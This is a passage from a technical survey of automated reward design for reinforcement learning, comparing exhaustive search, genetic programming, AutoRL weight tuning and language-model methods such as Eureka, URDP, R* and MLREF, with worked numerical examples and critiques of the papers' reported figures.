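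One such success in the audit is the racing game, where Jaritz and colleagues trained a policy that averaged about 73 km/h. They compared four reward functions, three of them new. All four reward speed along the road, and the existing one rewards only that. The new ones also take the car's heading into account and penalise distance from the middle of the road. One applies the penalty at any distance, another only beyond the road's edge, and the third increases it smoothly around the edge. Jaritz and colleagues noted that the cars did not take the best line around the track, partly because they always tried to stay in the middle. The formulas show some of the work involved, but not how many drafts came before them or how long the tuning took.

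The human-designed rewards in Ma and colleagues' experiments came with the benchmarks. The active reinforcement learning researchers who designed the tasks also wrote the rewards, so Ma and colleagues treat them as expert work. The learning algorithm's settings had also been tuned to make these rewards work well. The rewards' performance therefore partly reflects this tuning, an advantage they would lose with another learning algorithm.

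Coding models make the label "human-designed" even vaguer. Ma and colleagues report that their system can improve a reward that a person wrote, or revise one in response to a person's written comments, and it is unclear whether the result should count as human-designed. The driving papers in the audit date from 2017 to 2020, and Booth and colleagues published their study in early 2023, so they don't show how engineers work when a language model can write the first draft. In 2026, Lee and colleagues still describe manual design as slow and dominated by trial and error, but they cite Booth and colleagues for this, so it is not new evidence about current practice.

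The label can therefore refer to a first draft, the best of four attempts in an hour, or a reward that specialists have tuned for years along with the learner. An automated method that beats a first draft may save an engineer time, but only beating a carefully tuned reward would suggest that it can find rewards people miss.

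## How automated reward search works

In an automated reward search, a program takes over the engineer's trial and error. It proposes candidate rewards and uses the fitness of the policies trained on them to choose the next ones. The search's designer must decide which rewards the program can propose. A larger space is more likely to contain a very good reward, but the search may need many more training runs to find it.

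### Testing every candidate

Singh and colleagues found the best reward for the hungry-thirsty gridworld by exhaustive search. They allowed only certain values between −1 and 1 and tested all 3,240 candidates. For each one, their program ran new agents through full lifetimes in randomly sampled layouts and averaged their fitness. It repeated this for a range of learning rates and exploration rates and used the best average as the reward's score, so a reward wasn't penalized for needing a different learning rate from the others.

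Simulating one lifetime under each reward takes 243 million steps in total, and the repetitions multiply that number. The search was practical because a gridworld step takes almost no computation.

A second search in the same paper covered 54,000 rewards in a world with two boxes. When the agent opens a box with food in it, it has one step to eat before the food escapes. In one version, no food appears during the first half of the agent's life. The best reward there gives a hungry agent −0.05 on an ordinary step but −0.01 if a box has just opened. Agents with this reward practised opening boxes before there was anything to eat, so they ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning about boxes at that point.

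The reward in this world depends on hunger and on whether each box is closed, half open or open. That makes 18 combinations, some of which can't occur. With two possible values for each combination, a full grid would have 262,144 reward functions, and with five values, about 3.8 trillion. Exhaustive search is infeasible for a robot, whose reward may depend on dozens of continuous variables. Singh and colleagues used it to see what good rewards look like, and left faster methods to later work.

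### Adjusting the reward during one lifetime

An agent that plans ahead chooses its actions according to the reward it expects, so a small change to a number in the reward function slightly changes how likely the agent is to take each action. A researcher who knows how the agent plans can calculate the size of that effect. Policy-gradient algorithms, a standard family of learning methods, estimate from experience which changes in the action probabilities would raise the return.

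Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, combined these two ideas. Their method estimates which way to move the numbers in the reward to raise the fitness, moves them a little in that direction, and repeats this while the agent is running:

```
θ  ←  θ + step size × (estimated change in fitness per unit change in θ)
```

Here θ again stands for the reward parameters. The search happens during the agent's lifetime, so it doesn't need a separate training run for every candidate. Sorg and colleagues proved that the method converges to an approximate solution, and found that it improved the reward functions of agents with various limitations.

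In exchange, the method needs a reward whose numbers can change smoothly, and a researcher must be able to calculate how those changes affect the agent's decisions. Its small steps can raise the weight of a term already in the formula, but they can't add a missing term, such as one for thirst.

### Evolving whole programs

Genetic programming can add terms to a reward function. It starts with a population of random programs, tests each one, and produces the next generation by randomly editing the better programs or combining pieces of two of them. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, searched for reward functions this way using PushGP, whose programs can in principle express any computable function.

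Niekum also used the hungry-thirsty world. When the programs could read only hunger and thirst, the evolved reward did better than the best one from the exhaustive search, because evolution wasn't restricted to a grid of values. Adding the agent's two coordinates made the space much larger and slowed progress until about the tenth generation, but the final reward was slightly better still. Niekum then added two or four variables that held random whole numbers from 0 to 4. These slowed the search relatively little, because evolution favored programs that ignored them.

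Niekum's two-page paper doesn't give the number of programs in a generation, so the size of its search can't be compared with the 3,240 candidates in the exhaustive search. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) claimed only "possible scalability" for the method in a longer article, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*. Most random edits to a program are useless or harmful, and a search can try thousands of them only if each test takes little computation. Gridworld tests meet that condition, which makes a gridworld an easy setting for the method.

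(When Ma and colleagues introduce Eureka, they describe earlier evolutionary searches, including Niekum's, as tuning only the parameters of given templates. That is true of the AutoRL systems below, but Niekum's search evolved the whole program.)

### Tuning a handful of weights

For robots with neural network policies, researchers at Google kept the structure fixed and searched only the numbers. Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, trained a wheeled robot to drive through office buildings using a laser distance sensor. For the task of driving to a given point, they wrote six terms by hand, and the search found these weights:

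```
reward = −  0.446                              on every step
         −  0.333  × distance to the goal
         −  0.120                              for a collision
         −  0.153  × turning speed
         +  0.671  × distance to the nearest obstacle
         + 16.081                              for reaching the goal
```

The search ran 1,000 trials, 100 at a time. The first 100 trials used random weights. After that, an algorithm called CMA-ES chose the weights. It samples them from a probability distribution centered near those that have scored well, then shifts and reshapes the distribution as new scores come in. Each trial trained a policy for 5 million steps, which took about 12 hours, so running the trials one after another would have taken about 500 days. Chiang and colleagues report that training the 1,000 agents took 12 days.

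Even this covers little of the space, because six weights with ten possible values each make a million combinations. Chiang and colleagues tuned the sizes of the neural networks in a second search, with the reward fixed, because the space grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

The individual weights are hard to interpret and don't reliably show what matters in a task. The same procedure set the collision penalty at 0.12 in the first task and about 34 in a second, where the robot follows a given path. The smaller penalty doesn't necessarily mean that collisions are less serious in the first task, because the other terms differ too and the first reward function already gives the robot reward at every step for keeping away from obstacles.

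In training, the robot reached its goal in 90% of attempts with automatically tuned settings, against 54% with hand-tuned ones. In three unfamiliar simulated buildings, the gap was much smaller, at 89% against 86.5%, probably in part because these tests allowed more time. The extra time helped the hand-tuned robot, which took longer routes because it tended to alternate between driving forwards and backwards. On the path-following task, the success rates were 98.7% with automatic tuning and 88.3% with hand-tuning.

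Another possible reason is that the search could set the distance at which the robot counts as having arrived. It chose 1 metre, whereas the tests used 25 cm. If the search scored policies by that distance, part of the gain in training came from the larger target. The AutoRL robot also had tuned networks, so the reward explains only some of its performance.

*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) applied automated search to the rewards for four simulated bodies that have to walk or stand up. The original rewards have three or four terms, for progress, effort, impacts and staying alive, and the search changed only their weights. It chose the weights with a *Gaussian-process bandit*, which uses the results so far to predict the fitness of other weights and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. It next tries weights where the predicted fitness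 is high or the uncertainty is large.

Each search trained up to 1,000 policies. With SAC, a learning algorithm that reuses old experience, each policy took 2 million steps, so a full search took 2 billion. With PPO on the humanoid tasks, each policy took about 158 million steps, and a full search would take about 158 billion.

Faust and colleagues compared tuning the reward with tuning the learner's settings, such as the learning rate, on the same budget. With SAC, tuning the reward worked better on all four tasks, and by 489% on the hardest, a walking humanoid. With PPO, it worked better on two of the four. The best weights also differed between learners. For the walking humanoid, the best weight on speed was 0.92 times the weight on effort with SAC and 0.40 times with PPO. Each figure comes from one search, and many other settings may have been almost as good, but the difference is what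 one would expect if the best reward depends on the learner.

Sparse signals can hinder the search as well as the agent. In the standing-up task, few policies reached the goal height of about 1.4 metres. Many got stuck at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, roughly sitting up or rising to one knee. A fitness that only recorded success would have scored nearly all of these policies as zero and given the search no information about which weights to try next. Faust and colleagues used the height reached as the fitness instead. A designer who searches for rewards rather than writing them may still have to write a dense measure of progress, although choosing a single quantity is easier than balancing four.

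| Search | What it can change | Tested on | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | four numbers | gridworld | 3,240 |
| Gradient ascent | numbers in a given reward | agents with various limitations | none trained separately |
| Genetic programming | the whole program | gridworld | more than ten generations |
| AutoRL, driving | four or six weights and a few distances | simulated robot, then a real one | 1,000 |
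| AutoRL, walking | three or four weights | simulated bodies | up to 1,000 |

Only one search in the table could write its own reward terms, and it ran in a gridworld. The AutoRL searches involved policies that were far more demanding to train, and used about a thousand training runs to tune a handful of numbers. Varying the reward's structure as well would have required many more runs, unless some method could rule out most of the bad programs before training.

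### What a language model adds

The task description and variable names guide a language model towards sensible rewards. Before any policy is trained, the model thus provides a statistical *prior*, an estimate of which programs are likely to be good.

Niekum's search had to test its variables to find that some were random. A language model could probably exclude a random variable without testing it if the name were descriptive, such as `random_1`, but not if it were called `x3`.

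The prior is probably better at structure than at numbers. It might well produce a penalty for thirst, but the words "hungry" and "thirsty" give no reason to choose 0.04. Ma and colleagues similarly suspect that human designers usually know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a reward.

*Language to Rewards* (Yu et al., 2023) uses a language model's prior knowledge to choose reward terms from a fixed set. A person first writes a template for describing movements and a function to compute each reward term. A language model fills in the template for the task, and a second model turns the description into calls to the functions and sets their parameters. The final reward is the sum of the chosen terms.

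Ma and colleagues built their own version for comparison with Eureka. For a humanoid that should run as fast as possible, it produced a reward equivalent to:

```
reward = − |torso height − 1.1| − |speed − 3.6| − |angle to the target|
```

The available reward terms included one for matching a target speed but none for running as fast as possible, so this reward decreases when the humanoid runs faster than 3.6. The resulting policy did no better than one trained directly on the fitness function.

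For the task of pouring water from a kettle into a bucket with two robot hands, the menu included distances between objects. One term in the resulting reward pulls the kettle's handle towards the bucket's handle, and another, with equal weight, pulls the kettle's spout to the same place, although the handle and spout can't both be there. The policy trained with this reward succeeded 7% of the time.

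Yu and colleagues' approach did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but much worse on harder ones, even when both had tested only 16 rewards per run. Ma and colleagues modelled its terms on the human-designed rewards where they could, which should have helped it, but they acknowledge that the choice of template and terms can drastically affect the results. Their experiment shows that this particular set of terms was too narrow, and a person with more time might have written a better one. But somebody would have to write a new set for each new kind of robot or task, which is part of the work that automated search is supposed to save.

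*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes how Text2Reward and Eureka use a language model to write reward code and then improve it using feedback. Instead of choosing from a fixed menu, the model can use any variable the environment provides, combine variables in any way, and add conditions. The space is roughly as large as that of genetic programming, but the search has a much better starting point.

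### Eureka, step by step

Eureka gives the language model the task description and part of the environment's source code. A script first cuts the code down to the parts that define the state and action variables, so that it fits into the model's input and doesn't reveal the simulator's internals. If the environment comes with a reward, Eureka leaves it out.

The prompt also contains the same general advice for every task. One tip is to squeeze the reward or its terms into a fixed range, for instance with an exponential, and to give each such term its own named scale. The exponentials in the robot-hand reward therefore probably come partly from the prompt and partly from the model. Another instruction is to return each term separately along with the total.

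**Sixteen samples.** The model writes 16 reward programs independently from the same prompt. Some won't run, because the code has an error or uses a variable that doesn't exist. If 70% of the programs were faulty and the faults were independent, the chance that all 16 fail would be:

```
0.7¹⁶ ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%
```

If each program had a 90% chance of being faulty, the chance that all 16 were faulty would be about 19%, assuming independent faults. The faults are unlikely to be fully independent, because all 16 programs come from the same model and prompt. If the model gets the format of a variable wrong, it may make the same mistake in every program. In practice, Ma and colleagues found at least one working program in the first batch for every environment they tried.

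Eureka trains a policy on each reward program that runs without errors, using PPO with the same settings each time. At intervals during training, it records the value of each reward term and the policy's fitness.

**Selection.** The program whose policy has the highest fitness wins the round. Eureka is a *supervised* search because it uses the benchmark's own score while it runs, as do the exhaustive and AutoRL searches. An *unsupervised* search never uses this score. In Lee and colleagues' method, for example, a model that can interpret images rates how far the robot got with the task, based on still frames from a recording.

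**Summary.** Eureka turns its records for the winner into text, which Ma and colleagues call *reward reflection*. For the cube reward, an invented summary might look like this:

```
checkpoint         1      2      3      4      5
reaching         0.05   0.40   0.85   0.90   0.90
lifting          0.00   0.00   0.00   0.00   0.00
success rate     0.00   0.00   0.00   0.00   0.00
```

An arm that never moved would have the same success rate. The other two rows show that the arm learned to reach the cube but never lifted it, so the reward may need a term for grasping.

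The prompt also explains how to interpret the numbers. If a term barely changes during training, the model should consider rescaling, rewriting or dropping it. If one term is much larger than the others, the model should rescale it. If the success rate stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole reward. Following this last rule exactly for the invented summary would also discard the reaching term, which works.

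The summary only covers what the program measures, so it would not expose a policy that flicks the cube into the air.

The model then receives the winning program and its summary, and writes 16 new versions of the program. Unlike genetic programming, which edits programs at random, this method lets the model change whatever the summary suggests is wrong.

All 16 new versions start from the best reward of the previous round. In the button-pressing example, Eureka kept the best of the eight rewards and dropped the other seven, along with any useful terms in them. Even if a round's best reward is worse than the previous round's, the next round builds on it, but Eureka stores the best reward from all rounds and returns that one at the end.

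**Repetition.** A run consists of five rounds. Because a run can get stuck improving a poor first idea, Ma and colleagues carry out five independent runs for each task:

```
16 samples × 5 rounds           =  80 candidates per run
80 candidates × 5 runs          = 400 candidates per task
400 candidates × 29 tasks       = 11,600 candidates in total
```

The search trains somewhat fewer policies than it generates programs, since some of the programs don't run. At the end, Ma and colleagues train five new policies under each final reward and average their results, using the best of ten checkpoints from each training run. The new policies matter because the winning score in a search is partly luck.

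Per task, Eureka proposes fewer than half as many candidates as the AutoRL searches did, while searching a vastly larger space. The tasks and simulators differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it gives an idea of how much the prior is worth. (How Eureka's rewards compare with human-designed ones is a separate question.)

### Eureka's internal tests

Ma and colleagues also tested which parts of Eureka matter. They ran these tests in 2023, mostly with the March version of that year's GPT-4, so the results are more useful for understanding why the method was designed as it was than for judging what a current model needs.

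Ma and colleagues tested whether revising rewards works better than writing more of them. They had the model write 32 first attempts and compared the best of these with Eureka's best after two rounds of 16. The two rounds did better on average on the 20 two-handed tasks and on the nine other robot tasks. Because the number of candidates was the same, the advantage must come from the revision or from luck. Ma and colleagues conclude that the evolutionary search is indispensable for Eureka's final performance, but the test doesn't support a claim that strong, because nobody compared five rounds of 16 with 80 first attempts. In later tests by other researchers, the gains shrank as the number of rounds grew.

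A second test replaced the summary with the fitness values alone. On the nine robot tasks, this reduced the average normalized score by 28.6%, and the loss was much greater for robots with many joints and sensors. The normalized score is:

```
(method's fitness − fitness with the sparse reward)
───────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
|fitness with the human reward − fitness with the sparse reward|
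```

A score of 0 means the method did no better than training on the fitness directly, and 1 means it matched the human-designed reward. Scores have no upper limit. For example, if a method reaches a fitness of 8 and the human-designed reward reaches 6, the method's score is 1.5 when the sparse reward reaches 2, but 3 when the sparse reward reaches 5. Tasks where the human-designed reward is only slightly better than the sparse one can therefore dominate the average. The 28.6% is a rough figure because it comes from only nine tasks, although it makes sense that a model would revise a reward better if it were told which term had failed.

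Ma and colleagues also swapped GPT-4 for the weaker GPT-3.5. The results got worse but still matched or exceeded those of the human-designed rewards on most of the nine robot tasks. The search procedure can evidently make up for some of the model's weakness, but a better model finds better rewards within the same number of training runs.

Future improvements on these tasks may have a different cause. Both sets of tasks became public around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended, so Ma and colleagues think that data probably contained little about them. A more recent model's training data may include the benchmarks' code, including the human-designed rewards. If such a model writes an excellent reward on its first attempt, it may be partly reproducing one of those.

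## Searching for the logic and the numbers separately

In Eureka, the language model writes a reward's terms and its numbers together, and both are tested by training a single policy. If the terms are right but one weight is far off, the policy can fail as badly as it would with useless terms, and the search drops the reward. Several later methods instead have a language model propose the terms and a numerical procedure set the weights.

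Splitting the job doesn't automatically help, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that one structure in five is good, that a good structure works with one in ten of the weight settings a model might write for it, and that the budget is 80 policy trainings. The chance of finding at least one working reward is then:

```
80 structures, one setting each            1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.10)⁸⁰ = 80%
 8 structures, ten random settings each    1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.65)⁸  = 67%
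16 structures, five tuned settings each    1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.90)¹⁶ = 96%
```

The 0.65 in the middle line is the chance that at least one of ten random settings works. Trying ten random settings for each structure does worse than trying each structure only once, because four in five structures are bad and each bad one uses up ten trainings. The last line assumes a tuner that learns from failed settings and finds working weights within five trainings for 90% of good structures. Searching separately therefore helps only if the tuner is much better than guessing or can set the weights without training more policies.

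### Do language models set numbers badly?

The case for separation depends on language models being better at choosing reward terms than at choosing the numbers that weight them. Yang and colleagues, whose Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process (URDP) separates the two, looked at Eureka searches in which performance got worse along the way. In 75% of these setbacks, the model had changed only the weights. On a humanoid task, it kept switching between a few sets of weights without settling on one.

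The 75% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the model's edits change only the weights. That share may be very high, since *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that the gains from later rounds shrink because the model is mostly tuning coefficients by then. If 75% of all edits changed only the weights, 75% of the bad edits would too, even if the model were no worse at setting weights than at choosing terms.

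Yang and colleagues also report setbacks in 23% of tasks for Eureka and 1% for URDP, on nine robot tasks from the simulator Isaac Gym. A single task would be 11% of the nine, so these must be percentages of something smaller, perhaps rounds or runs.

Replacing the numerical optimiser is a better test. In one version of URDP, the language model set the weights in a separate stage, using the same kind of prompts as Eureka. This version did worse than the full method with the same number of policy trainings. Another version, in which the model set terms and weights together, also did worse than the full method. These experiments support using a numerical optimiser more clearly than they support separate stages, since separate stages without the optimiser also did worse.

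The model in those experiments was DeepSeek-V3 from December 2024, and newer models may be better with numbers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, ran a similar test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their system normally sets weights partly from training records, and in the test the model had to choose them alone:

| Task | With training records | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Walking on four legs (task score) | 12.47 | 11.68 |
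| Opening a bottle (success) | 0.987 | 0.829 |
| Stacking blocks (success) | 0.313 | 0.044 |

On average, the model alone kept 64% of the full system's performance. Most of the loss comes from block stacking, where even the full system rarely succeeded and its results varied a lot between training runs. On the other two tasks, the model alone kept about 89%. The newer model still seems to benefit from help with the weights, but three tasks are too few to measure how much.

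*RF-Agent* (2026), another reward search, handles the logic and the numbers separately but leaves both to the language model. In response to one kind of request, the model changes the structure, for instance by adding or removing a term, and in response to another it adjusts the weights. This ensures that the search tries both kinds of change, but the search depends on the model's skill with numbers.

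### Fitting the numbers to comparisons

R\*, by Li and colleagues, sets a reward's parameters using judgements of which of two pieces of behaviour is better. It keeps a population of rewards and divides each into modules, which are roughly its terms. The language model produces new rewards by editing old ones, as in Eureka. R\* also uses *crossover*, which exchanges modules between rewards.

Suppose one reward function for the cube has a good reaching term but nothing for grasping, and another has a good grasping term but rewards the arm for moving away from the cube. Neither trains a successful policy, but crossover can combine the two good terms in one program. Eureka builds each round on only the best reward function from the previous one, so it would lose at least one of the good terms.

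The new reward still needs suitable numbers. For these, the language model writes several *critics*, short programs that compare two segments of recorded behaviour and pick the better one. A critic for the cube might look like this:

```python
def prefers_b(a, b):
    return max(b.cube_height) > max(a.cube_height)
```

Acting as a critic is probably easier for a language model than setting weights, because a critic only has to judge which segment is better, while a weight also has to reflect how much better it is.

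R\* then adjusts the parameters until the reward ranks the segments as the critics do. The usual formula for this is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which turns the difference between two total rewards into a probability:

```
P(B is better than A) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(A) − R(B)))
```

Take two segments and a reward with two terms. In segment A, the arm stays close to the cube without lifting it, and the reaching term adds up to 8. In segment B, the arm is less often close but lifts the cube for a moment, so reaching adds up to 5 and lifting to 2. The probability depends on the weights:

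| Weights (reach, lift) | R(A) | R(B) | P(B is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 8 | 7 | 0.27 |
| (1, 3) | 8 | 11 | 0.95 |

If the critics prefer B, the weights (1, 3) fit their verdict much better. A fitting procedure can get there by gradient ascent, moving each weight in the direction that makes the verdict more probable. Starting from (1, 1) with a step size of 0.1, one step gives:

```
change        0.1 × (1 − 0.27) × (5 − 8, 2 − 0) = (−0.22, +0.15)
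new weights   (0.78, 1.15)
P(B)          0.49
```

The step lowers the weight on reaching, which favoured the wrong segment, and raises the weight on lifting. With both weights positive, this comparison requires only that the lifting weight be more than 1.5 times the reaching weight. With no other comparison, the procedure would keep lowering the reaching weight until it was negative. A second pair of segments, both without a lift, would prevent this if the critics preferred the one where the arm got closer. Determining the weights takes many comparisons, but these can come from recorded behaviour, so each adjustment requires some arithmetic and no new policy training.

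The recordings have to contain the relevant behaviour, though. If no policy has lifted the cube yet, the lifting totals are all zero and the comparisons provide no information about the lifting weight.

### When the critics are wrong

An error by the critics carries over into the reward. If they had ranked A higher, the same step would have raised the weight on reaching and lowered the weight on lifting. The critic above also ranks an arm that flicks the cube into the air above one that lifts it slowly and holds it a little lower, and a reward fitted to that ranking would train the arm to flick the cube.

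To reduce errors, R\* uses only segments on which at least three of five critics agree. If each critic is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But the same language model writes all five, so they may well share a mistake. For example, if all five use the cube's height as their measure, all five will favor flicking. Also, when five critics choose between two segments, at least three always agree, so the rule discards a pair only if critics can return a tie or give no answer. Requiring all five to agree would discard more pairs but leave fewer wrong verdicts among the rest.

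Critics' verdicts can be correct and still lead to a poor training reward. In the hungry-thirsty gridworld, comparing segments by fitness would never lead to the thirst penalty that helped the agent learn. Critics need to recognise progress as well as success, which brings back some of the difficulty of designing a dense reward.

Fitting a reward to short segments can also mislead, because the reward can match the critics' rankings of every short segment and still fail over a long episode. In the hovering example, 50 steps next to the cube earn the arm 45, so a bonus of 50 is enough to rank an immediate lift above that segment. But hovering forever is worth 90, so the best policy with that bonus is still to hover.

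Li and colleagues tested R\* on eight manipulation tasks from Isaac Gym and the two-handed Dexterity benchmark. They report that agents learned faster and reached higher final success with its rewards than with Eureka's. That comparison combines the effects of the population, crossover and fitted parameters, so on its own it doesn't show how much the critics contributed.

*Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* also uses rankings to correct a reward's numbers. It updates the parameters when the ranking under the reward disagrees with the language model's ranking. The language model can also change a specific parameter in response to feedback from execution. On a peg-insertion task, it raised one parameter to encourage the robot to line the peg up with the hole. These adjustments continue while the policy is learning, whereas a fit made before training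 fixes the numbers for the whole run.

### Tuning the weights by training policies

URDP doesn't rely on critics. It trains a policy for every weight setting it tests, so it has to make each test count.

The search starts with the language model writing several rewards for the same task, with instructions to make them diverse. URDP then gives each term an *uncertainty score*, which measures how few of the rewards contain it:

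```
uncertainty = 1 − (rewards with a close match for the term) / (all rewards)
```

Two terms match if their similarity in wording or meaning is above 0.95. If 14 of 16 rewards contain a term for reaching the cube, that term's uncertainty is 0.125. A penalty for fast spinning that appears in two of the 16 has an uncertainty of 0.875. URDP combines the scores of a reward's terms into a score for the whole reward and removes rewards whose terms duplicate those of another reward.

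This screening avoids tuning the same structure twice, but it doesn't test whether the structure works. Agreement between samples shows what the model tends to write. If the model misinterprets the task, many of the samples may contain the same useless term.

Rare terms can be valuable. Yang and colleagues found that terms with uncertainty above 0.9 often did not appear in the human-designed rewards. One such term penalized angular velocity for a robot hand that turns an object. A search that kept only the most common terms would have missed this penalty, and removing it from the finished reward made the trained policies worse.

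For each remaining reward, URDP tunes the weights with *Bayesian optimisation*. Like the AutoRL search for walking bodies, it predicts the scores of untested weights with a Gaussian process. It then looks for the setting with the highest *expected improvement*, which is the average amount by which the score would beat the current best, counting any shortfall as zero. If the best success rate so far is 60%, a setting certain to score 65% has an expected improvement of 5 points. A setting with equal chances of 40% and 80% has one of 10 points, so the optimiser tries it first, although its average score is lower.

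URDP changes this standard method by multiplying the expected improvement by a penalty for moving away from the best weights so far:

```
penalty factor = exp(− Σ uncertainty × (new weight − best weight)²)
```

Changing one weight by 1 multiplies the expected improvement by 0.88 if the term's uncertainty is 0.125, and by 0.42 if it is 0.875. URDP therefore explores the weights of common terms more freely than those of rare ones. Yang and colleagues justify this by assuming that performance varies more smoothly with the weight of an uncertain term. A term's rarity doesn't guarantee that, and the spin penalty for the robot hand clearly mattered. Still, URDP's version of Bayesian optimisation matched or beat the standard one on all the Isaac Gym tasks with 80% as many policy trainings. Most of the benefit may come from Bayesian optimisation itself, since URDP's changes to it save only about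 a fifth of the trainings.

The number of weight settings URDP may test also depends on the uncertainty of the whole reward. In the July 2025 preprint by Yang and colleagues, the text and the pseudocode contradict each other on this point. The text gives uncertain rewards more tests, but the pseudocode divides a base number of tests by the uncertainty, which gives them fewer. With a base number of 10, dividing gives 20 tests at an uncertainty of 0.5 and 100 at 0.1. In the version published in October 2025, the base number is an upper limit and uncertain rewards again get more tests. That fits multiplication, which gives five tests at 0.5 and one at 0.1. Anyone who reimplemented URDP from the preprint's pseudocode would have spent most of the budget on the rewards that, according to the method, least need tuning.

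When tuning ends, the language model receives the success rates, statistics on each term, the uncertainty scores and the best rewards so far. It then proposes new terms.

Yang and colleagues compared URDP with Eureka on 35 simulated tasks, using the same language model and the same learning settings for both. The scores come from searches with equal budgets, and the training counts show how many policies each method needed to reach its best reward:

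| Tasks | Eureka's score | URDP's score | Eureka's trainings | URDP's trainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from Isaac Gym | 1.61 | 3.42 | 69 | 40 |
| 20 two-handed | 46.6% | 67.5% | 80 | 58 |
| 6 from ManiSkill2 | 44.9% | 79.2% | 99 | 32 |

The Isaac Gym scores are normalized as in Eureka's internal tests, with no upper limit, so a few tasks could account for much of the gain. The other two benchmarks use success rates, which can't exceed 100%, so their gains of 21 and 34 percentage points are easier to trust.

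Two of the paper's headline figures look somewhat better than the results in its table. The paper reports a 132% improvement on Isaac Gym, but the averages give 113%. It also reports that URDP needs 52.4% as many policy trainings as Eureka. That figure comes from adding up the three benchmark averages, which gives the six ManiSkill2 tasks as much weight as the 20 two-handed ones. If every task counts equally, the share is about 61%.

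### Reusing terms that have worked

MLREF, the system by Liu and colleagues, keeps a pool of named terms from one round to the next. Each term comes with a description of its purpose and inputs. The language model can add or delete a term, change its code, or replace both its code and its description. To build a reward, the system selects terms from the pool and takes their weighted sum.

The weights combine two estimates of how useful a term is. One is the language model's own judgment. The other comes from the records of the previous policy training and measures how closely the term's reward rose and fell with the policy's performance. A useful term may come first and the performance later, so the system also compares the two series with a delay. Suppose that the records for the cube are:

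```
checkpoint       1      2      3      4      5
reaching       0.05   0.40   0.85   0.90   0.90
success rate   0.00   0.00   0.10   0.50   0.90
```

The correlation between the two rows is 0.69. Pairing each reaching value with the success rate two checkpoints later raises the correlation to almost 1, which fits the idea that the arm has to learn to reach the cube before it can lift it.

Like R\*'s comparisons, these estimates need no extra policy training. But a term can correlate with success without contributing to it. A policy that is learning to lift may also move more smoothly, and a term for smooth movement would then get a higher weight even if it hadn't helped the policy learn to lift. Correlation also ignores scale. If the language model multiplied a term's output by 100, the estimated weight would stay the same, and the term would have 100 times as much influence on the total.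 MLREF relies on the language model to detect such a term and change its code, so the model still does part of the work on numbers.

At the end of each round, the system discards any version of the pool whose reward performed much worse than the best so far. From the remaining versions, it keeps the best copy of each term. If none remain, it goes back to the previous pool and tells the model what failed.

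Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with Eureka and RF-Agent on 17 tasks with similar training budgets. On seven Isaac Gym tasks, MLREF's average normalized score was 3.29, against 2.63 for RF-Agent and 2.14 for Eureka. On ten two-handed tasks, its average success was 70.8%, against 66.4% for Eureka. MLREF was the best of the three on only six of the 17 tasks, and its lead over Eureka on the two-handed set depends on the kettle task, where it reached 90% and Eureka 44%. Without that task, Eureka would be very slightly ahead. The pool may make bad results rarer without improving the best ones, which would fit the way MLREF goes back after a failed round.

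### When a new term changes the best weights

The right value for one number depends on the rest of the reward. Suppose that a search has tuned the bonus for lifting the cube to 120, which is safely above the 90 that the arm can earn by hovering for ever. The language model then adds a sensible term that pays 0.5 per step for gripping the cube:

```
hover for ever                     0.9 / (1 − 0.99)         =  90
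grip without lifting for ever      (0.9 + 0.5) / (1 − 0.99) = 140
```

With a bonus of 120, the best policy is now to grip the cube and never lift it. The problem is the old bonus, although the new term looks harmful. A search that kept the tuned bonus and tested the term once would reject a useful idea. Searching for the logic and the numbers separately should prevent this mistake.

URDP avoids this by tuning the weights again for every structure, which requires more policy training runs. MLREF averages each term's usefulness over successive rounds, which keeps the estimates stable but assumes that a term that was useful in one combination will be useful in another. Crossover in R\* can create the same problem, because an imported term may need different parameters when combined with new terms. Refitting the parameters to comparisons can correct them with little compute, as long as the critics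 are right and the recordings show the behaviour that matters.

The methods also differ in which numbers they separate from the logic. URDP and MLREF tune the weights of whole terms, which suits the weighted sums that language models usually write. But the cube reward has a scale of 10 inside its tanh and a threshold of 2 cm, and changing a term's weight can't correct either. R\* fits the parameters of the reward more generally. Gradient-based fitting, however, needs a reward that changes smoothly with each number, and a bonus that switches on at a threshold doesn't change smoothly with that threshold.

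Even with the terms fixed, the best numbers can change during training. The updates in *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* act somewhat like a curriculum, with the weights shifting as the robot learns. A high weight on reaching helps while the arm still has to find the cube, but can encourage hovering once the arm has found it.

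## What a reward search costs and how the cost is reduced

Fitting a reward's weights to comparisons takes some arithmetic, while tuning them as URDP does takes dozens of policy trainings. Most researchers would call the first method more efficient, but they use that word for at least five different costs, and a method can lower one while raising another:

- Policy trainings: the number of candidate rewards under which the search trains a policy. A standard Eureka run has a budget of 80.
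- Environment steps: the simulated steps in all of these trainings together. A search that stops weak trainings early uses fewer steps without starting fewer trainings.
- Computing hours: the time for which the processors are busy. This depends on the simulator, the networks and the hardware as well as on the number of steps.
- Model tokens: the fragments of text that the language model reads and writes, for which providers usually charge.
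- Human time: the hours that people spend setting up the search, supervising it and checking the result.

All five measure the resources used to find a reward, not how quickly a policy learns from it afterward. Suppose that a human-designed reward trains a good policy in 2 million steps, and that a search taking 40 million steps finds a reward that needs only 1 million. The new reward saves 1 million steps per policy, so it has to train 40 policies to make up for the search. Someone who wants a single policy would use at least 40 million steps instead of 2 million. A search may still be worthwhile if the human-designed reward never produces a good enough policy. Li and colleagues report that agents learn faster with R\*'s rewards, but this result is about the finished rewards and doesn't show that the search used few resources.

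### What one search costs

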